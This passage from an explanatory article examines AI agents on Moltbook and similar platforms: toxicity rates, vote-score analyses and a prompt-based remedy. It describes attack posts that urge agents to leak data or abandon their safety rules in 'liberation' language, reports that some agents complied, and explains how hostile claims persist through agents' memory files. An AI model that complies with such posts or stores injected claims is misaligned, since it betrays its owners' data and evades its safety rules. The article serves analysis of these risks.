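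There is no evidence that X's ranking caused the episode. Ranking could have contributed by showing hostile threads to more people, who then mentioned Grok in them. To check, xAI would have to compare the threads where people mentioned Grok with those where they would have mentioned it under a chronological feed, and no outsider has the data.

### Agents that read, post and vote

Since January 2026, researchers have been able to watch large numbers of AI agents use Moltbook, a site for agents modelled on Reddit. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions such as posting or running software. On Moltbook, agents write posts, comment on them and vote.

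It is less clear how far they do so by themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having more than two million registered agents and no human users. But 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, points out that people can post through agents' accounts, and cites an estimate that humans may influence most of the active ones. People also write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, so an agent that insults somebody may be following its owner's instructions.

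10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first weeks. The model labelled 3.7% toxic, meaning they contained harassment, insults or hate speech. It labelled a further 12.9% manipulative, a category the researchers say is probably too broad, and 1.5% malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords. Very few people produced some of these posts, including a burst of spam that reached about 5,000 posts in a minute.

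*Form Without Function* (2026), which counted comments as well as posts, classified 27.6% of items as toxic, manipulative or malicious, compared with 18.3% in the other study. Politics was the most toxic topic, at 35.6%. Grok's instructions had required it to match the tone of the post it was answering, but most toxic comments in this study appeared under posts that weren't toxic, so these agents weren't just matching tone.

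Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, examined 137,485 Moltbook posts from nine days. They found that posts containing attacks had an average vote score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. The attacks included attempts to make other agents leak data or abandon their safety rules, often in the language of liberation and awakening. The researchers conclude that the platform's ranking amplifies such posts.

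That conclusion is weak because a few extreme scores could account for it. The highest-scoring post had 730,718 points, although the data contained only 27,269 agents. One agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once, which may explain scores like this. If attacks made up 4% of posts, as they did of content overall, there were about 5,500 attack posts. A single one with 730,000 points would raise their average by about 133 points, and two would account for the entire gap. The median would have been a better measure. Upvotes in general were extremely concentrated, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.6% of them in an analysis cited by *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026).

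*Form Without Function* found that the ten accounts with the most harmful content had received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. But those accounts had produced 141,258 harmful items, so they averaged less than one upvote per item, which is a weak reward. Votes on Moltbook may be a poor indicator of what agents or their owners approve of. A developer who used them as preference labels, as the Stanford team used Reddit's, would be training on something close to noise and fraud.

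The agents' responses to the attacks are more informative than the scores. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of the responses as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, such as warnings to other agents. In another 17%, agents discussed the post as an interesting philosophical question. Most of the attacks did not involve hostility between groups, and openly anti-human posts made up only 0.5% of the total. But the pattern resembles that in human feeds, where people who argue with a hostile post still add to its reply count.

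A post can also influence an agent for longer than it can influence a chatbot like Grok. Moltbook agents keep memory files that they reread in later sessions. If an agent saves a hostile claim from a post, the claim can return to its context a week later, after the platform has deleted the post. This happens without any change to the model's weights, and ending the effect requires removing the claim from the memory file as well as deleting the post.

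More controlled studies avoid some of Moltbook's problems. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) had simulated characters write short posts, vote on one another's posts and see the results in later rounds, while the researchers recorded every post and vote. Exposure to the feed made the agents' wording more alike, which is evidence that a feed can shape what agents write through context alone. More similar wording isn't necessarily more hostile, however, and the researchers limit their claims to the system they built.

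Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a platform where 32,000 language-model agents produced 7 million posts and interactions. As on human networks, similar agents tended to connect, and agents influenced one another. But their toxic posting followed different patterns from people's, which is a reason to check how closely such agents match human users before using them as stand-ins.

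Hashemi and Macy also propose a remedy, called Chain of Social Thought, which reminds an agent to avoid harmful posting. Like the instructions that xAI blamed, the reminder is part of the agent's context, but it discourages harmful posts instead of encouraging them. It costs little and requires no retraining. On an open platform such as Moltbook, however, each agent's owner decides what instructions it gets, so an owner who wants a provocative agent can leave the reminder out.
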